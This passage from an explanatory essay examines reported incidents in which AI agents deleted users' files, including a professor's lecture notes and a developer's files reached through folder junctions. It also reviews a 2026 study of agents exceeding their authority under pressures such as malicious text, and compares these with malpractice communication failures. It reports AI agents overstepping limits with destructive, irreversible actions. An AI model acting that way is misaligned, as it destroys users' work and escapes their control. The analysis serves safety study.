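A preview of the script's effects might have caught it. A list of 48,218 files, many of them outside the test folder, would probably have looked wrong to someone expecting to lose only a test copy. But the preview would have had to follow the junctions as the script did. If it had listed each junction as a single folder, everything would have looked fine.

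Watching the agent work would have been a poor safeguard. The deletion ran at about 470 files a second, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700. A remote backup would have made the files recoverable, and a script without permission to delete anything outside the test folder couldn't have deleted the originals.

### A syllabus deleted over lunch

On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes, according to Cross. He came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude as admitting, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude later recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps old versions of files.

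It is unclear whether Claude said beforehand that it would delete anything. *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, a report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва, says that Baude found Claude's admission after lunch and that he published the chat. Cross mentions no earlier warning. Even if Claude did announce the deletion as an assumption, Baude wasn't there to read it.

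The cause is also uncertain. Cross suggests a misread instruction, a fault in Claude's file tools or overly broad permissions, and notes that the model and the way it accessed Baude's files are not public. Claude's apology doesn't narrow this down, since "carelessness" could describe any of the three.

The reports also describe the request slightly differently. According to Cross, Baude asked Claude to renumber pages. In the Russian report, the task was to update page numbers in documents, which could mean the notes' references to pages in a textbook. Claude might reasonably have asked which he meant, but neither task involves deleting a syllabus, so the answer might not have prevented the deletion.

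If Claude misread the request and planned the deletion, a restatement would have saved the files, because Baude would have objected. If a tool failed, or a command did more than Claude intended, the restatement would have been correct but would not have saved them. Stopping for approval immediately before deleting would have worked in more of these cases, provided that Claude knew it was about to delete something. The question would have waited until Baude came back from lunch, delaying his page numbers by an hour.

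| Incident | Question at the start | Restatement at the start | List of deletions, with a wait for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | No, she had already given the answer | Probably not, unless the agent kept repeating it | Yes, if software enforced the wait |
| The developer's files | No, the limit was clear | No, the plan would have sounded right | Perhaps, if the list followed the junctions |
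| Baude's notes | Probably not | Only if Claude had misread the request | Probably, if Claude knew it was deleting |

### Why these incidents may be untypical

Tom's Hardware reported two other deletions in 2026. The headline of *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a clash between variables. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. These also sound like technical mistakes, not misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

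Public incident reports may understate how often unclear instructions do serious damage. The press has good reason to report that an agent deleted a professor's notes, but none to report that one used the wrong cutoff date in a spreadsheet. If the manager's vague request leads an agent to archive the wrong customers, she may never notice, or may be too embarrassed to post about it. Those who do post usually don't include the agent's full log, and they tend to remember their own instructions as clear.

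Nobody writes a news story about a question that prevented a deletion, so incident reports can't show how often asking works. They probably also leave out many cases in which asking would have worked.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Incident reports also can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many inboxes OpenClaw sorted without trouble. Zhang, Li and colleagues, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, measured a rate in a controlled test in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. In their opening example, which closely resembles Yue's experience, an agent deletes emails when asked only for suggestions.

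They turned these cases into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, a definition of what counted as finishing, and a list of actions that were off limits. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account oversteps, even if it finds the right fix. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness.

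According to the paper, a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep on one. This is misleading for ordinary work, because the researchers built every task around something that encourages agents to overstep. Agents also evidently overstep repeatedly on some tasks and handle others safely. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of cases, whereas an independent 19% chance of overstepping on every run would have produced about 47%. A company could therefore find many of its own risky tasks by testing.

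Unclear limits explain only part of the 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues list 14 kinds of pressure on the agent. An instruction with a vague scope and a phrase with two reasonable readings are unclear limits in the usual sense. Three other kinds also come from the user, such as an instruction that no longer applies or conflicting permissions. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings and include a tempting shortcut, a limit lost in a very large input, and malicious text with instructions to do something forbidden.

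The paper gives no separate rate for each kind, but we can estimate an upper limit on the share of oversteps that involved unclear limits. Malicious text appeared in 118 of the 286 tasks. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% of those with an ordinary pressure. If the 17.6% holds for all 118 tasks, they account for about 500 of the 1,315 runs in which agents overstepped. That leaves about 60% for the twelve ordinary pressures together. Unclear limits share that 60% with ten other pressures, so their own share is probably well below it, though it also depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers wrote.

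Agents overstepped less often when they had asked the user something before finishing (14.0% of runs) than when they hadn't (21.6%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. But in 214 of the 313 overstepping runs where the agent asked a question, every question came after the first forbidden action.

Asking looks far better if we count only questions that came before any overstep, since agents went on to overstep in about 5% of the runs in which they had asked and 25% of the rest. But this comparison is biased in favor of asking, because an agent that oversteps at its first step has no chance to ask beforehand, while one that behaves well throughout has the whole run to ask. Agents that ask may also be more cautious in general. The simulated user always knew the limits and refused every forbidden action agents proposed,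 unlike the people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before anyone treats the difference as an effect of asking.

More thinking did not help overall. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. They also weren't significantly more careful when overstepping would do direct harm. Liu and colleagues found much the same when they tested whether agents held back from risky tasks.

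### Communication failures in malpractice claims

Medicine has much larger collections of incidents, including malpractice claims, in which patients or their families seek compensation for harm. Insurers keep detailed files on these claims, which reviewers can read to count how often poor communication contributed. The insurer CRICO did this in *Malpractice Risks in Communication Failures* (2015) and found a communication failure in 30% of about 23,700 claims.

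*Frequency and Nature of Communication and Handoff Failures in Medical Malpractice Claims* (Humphrey, Sundberg and colleagues, 2022) found communication failures in 49% of about 500 CRICO claims, a higher rate than the other review found in its larger sample. The two reviews cover different years, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on what reviewers count as a communication failure. About half of the failures in the 2022 review were between staff and patients, which a better handoff between doctors would not fix.

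Handoffs played a part in 40% of these failures, or about 20% of all claims. The reviewers thought a structured handoff tool could have prevented 77% of the failed handoffs, or roughly 15% of all claims. That is a worthwhile share, but much smaller than the 49% of claims that involved these failures.

Contingency plans were among the details that staff most often failed to communicate. Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona (2023), in *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)*, found the same gap on a children's ward in Brazil, where doctors mentioned a contingency plan for only 16% of patients before training and 73% after it. Receivers gave summaries less often after the training, as also happened at first in Dongola. Soares and colleagues think the doctors saw repeating what they had just heard as a waste of time.

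Malpractice claims are a selected sample too. Most patients harmed by a medical error never make a claim, and those who do may be more likely to have felt ignored or misled, which would increase the share of claims that involve poor communication. The reviews also cover only cases where something went wrong. If half of all uneventful hospital stays included a similar communication lapse, finding such lapses in 49% of claims would be no evidence that they caused the harm.

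### Do most medical errors come from poor communication?

Articles about handoffs often state that poor communication causes 70% or 80% of medical errors. Soares and colleagues, for example, write that communication failure makes up as much as 70% of the causes of harm from health care, citing the Joint Commission's summary of sentinel events (unexpected events that kill or seriously harm a patient). The 80% figure usually comes from a Joint Commission centre's estimate that miscommunication at handoffs contributes to 80% of serious medical errors.

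The sentinel-event figures can't support a claim about medical errors in general. Hospitals report most of these events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission has warned that its figures cover only a small share of events and do not show how common each cause is. The figures also leave out the many errors that do little or no harm.

A share of events is also different from a share of causes. Suppose investigators study ten events, find three causes for each, and list poor communication as a cause of seven. Poor communication then contributed to 70% of the events but made up 23% of the causes (7 of 30). Fixing it might not have prevented those seven events if the other two causes in each were enough to do the harm.

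In *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication*, Clapper and Ching (2020) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it does not support the claim that communication failures cause most medical errors.

Part of the problem is careless citation. Soares and colleagues also write that most adverse events and errors result directly or indirectly from poor communication, citing CRICO's 2015 report. But the report found communication failures in only 30% of claims, and claims are not a sample of all errors. Writers could easily miscite the 19.2% figure for agents in the same way, by leaving out that it comes from tasks designed to tempt the agents.

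### Judging with hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. This hindsight bias also affects experts. A closely related bias leads people to judge a decision more harshly when it ends badly. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases, each with two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

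Reviewers of malpractice claims know that the patient came to harm, so they may see a missed warning in an exchange that would have seemed normal at the time. The same applies to reviewers of agent incidents. Without Dropbox, Baude's loss would have been permanent, and many people would have called it reckless to give Claude access to the folder, although his decision would have been the same.

Hindsight also makes it look obvious that Claude should have asked whether the test folder contained links to the original 48,218 files. Before the deletion, that was one of hundreds of things that might have gone wrong, and an agent that asked about all of them would be too annoying to use. It is fairer to suggest that an agent list what it is about to delete and wait, because it could do that without knowing which danger was real. This would also interrupt users fairly rarely, since few of the actions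 in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible.

A company could reduce both biases when it reviews its own agents. It could take logs from tasks that went badly and tasks that went well, cut each log off just before the decisive action, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcome whether the agent should have stopped to ask. If they would have stopped the successful runs just as often, the warning signs in the failed runs were probably less clear than they seem now.
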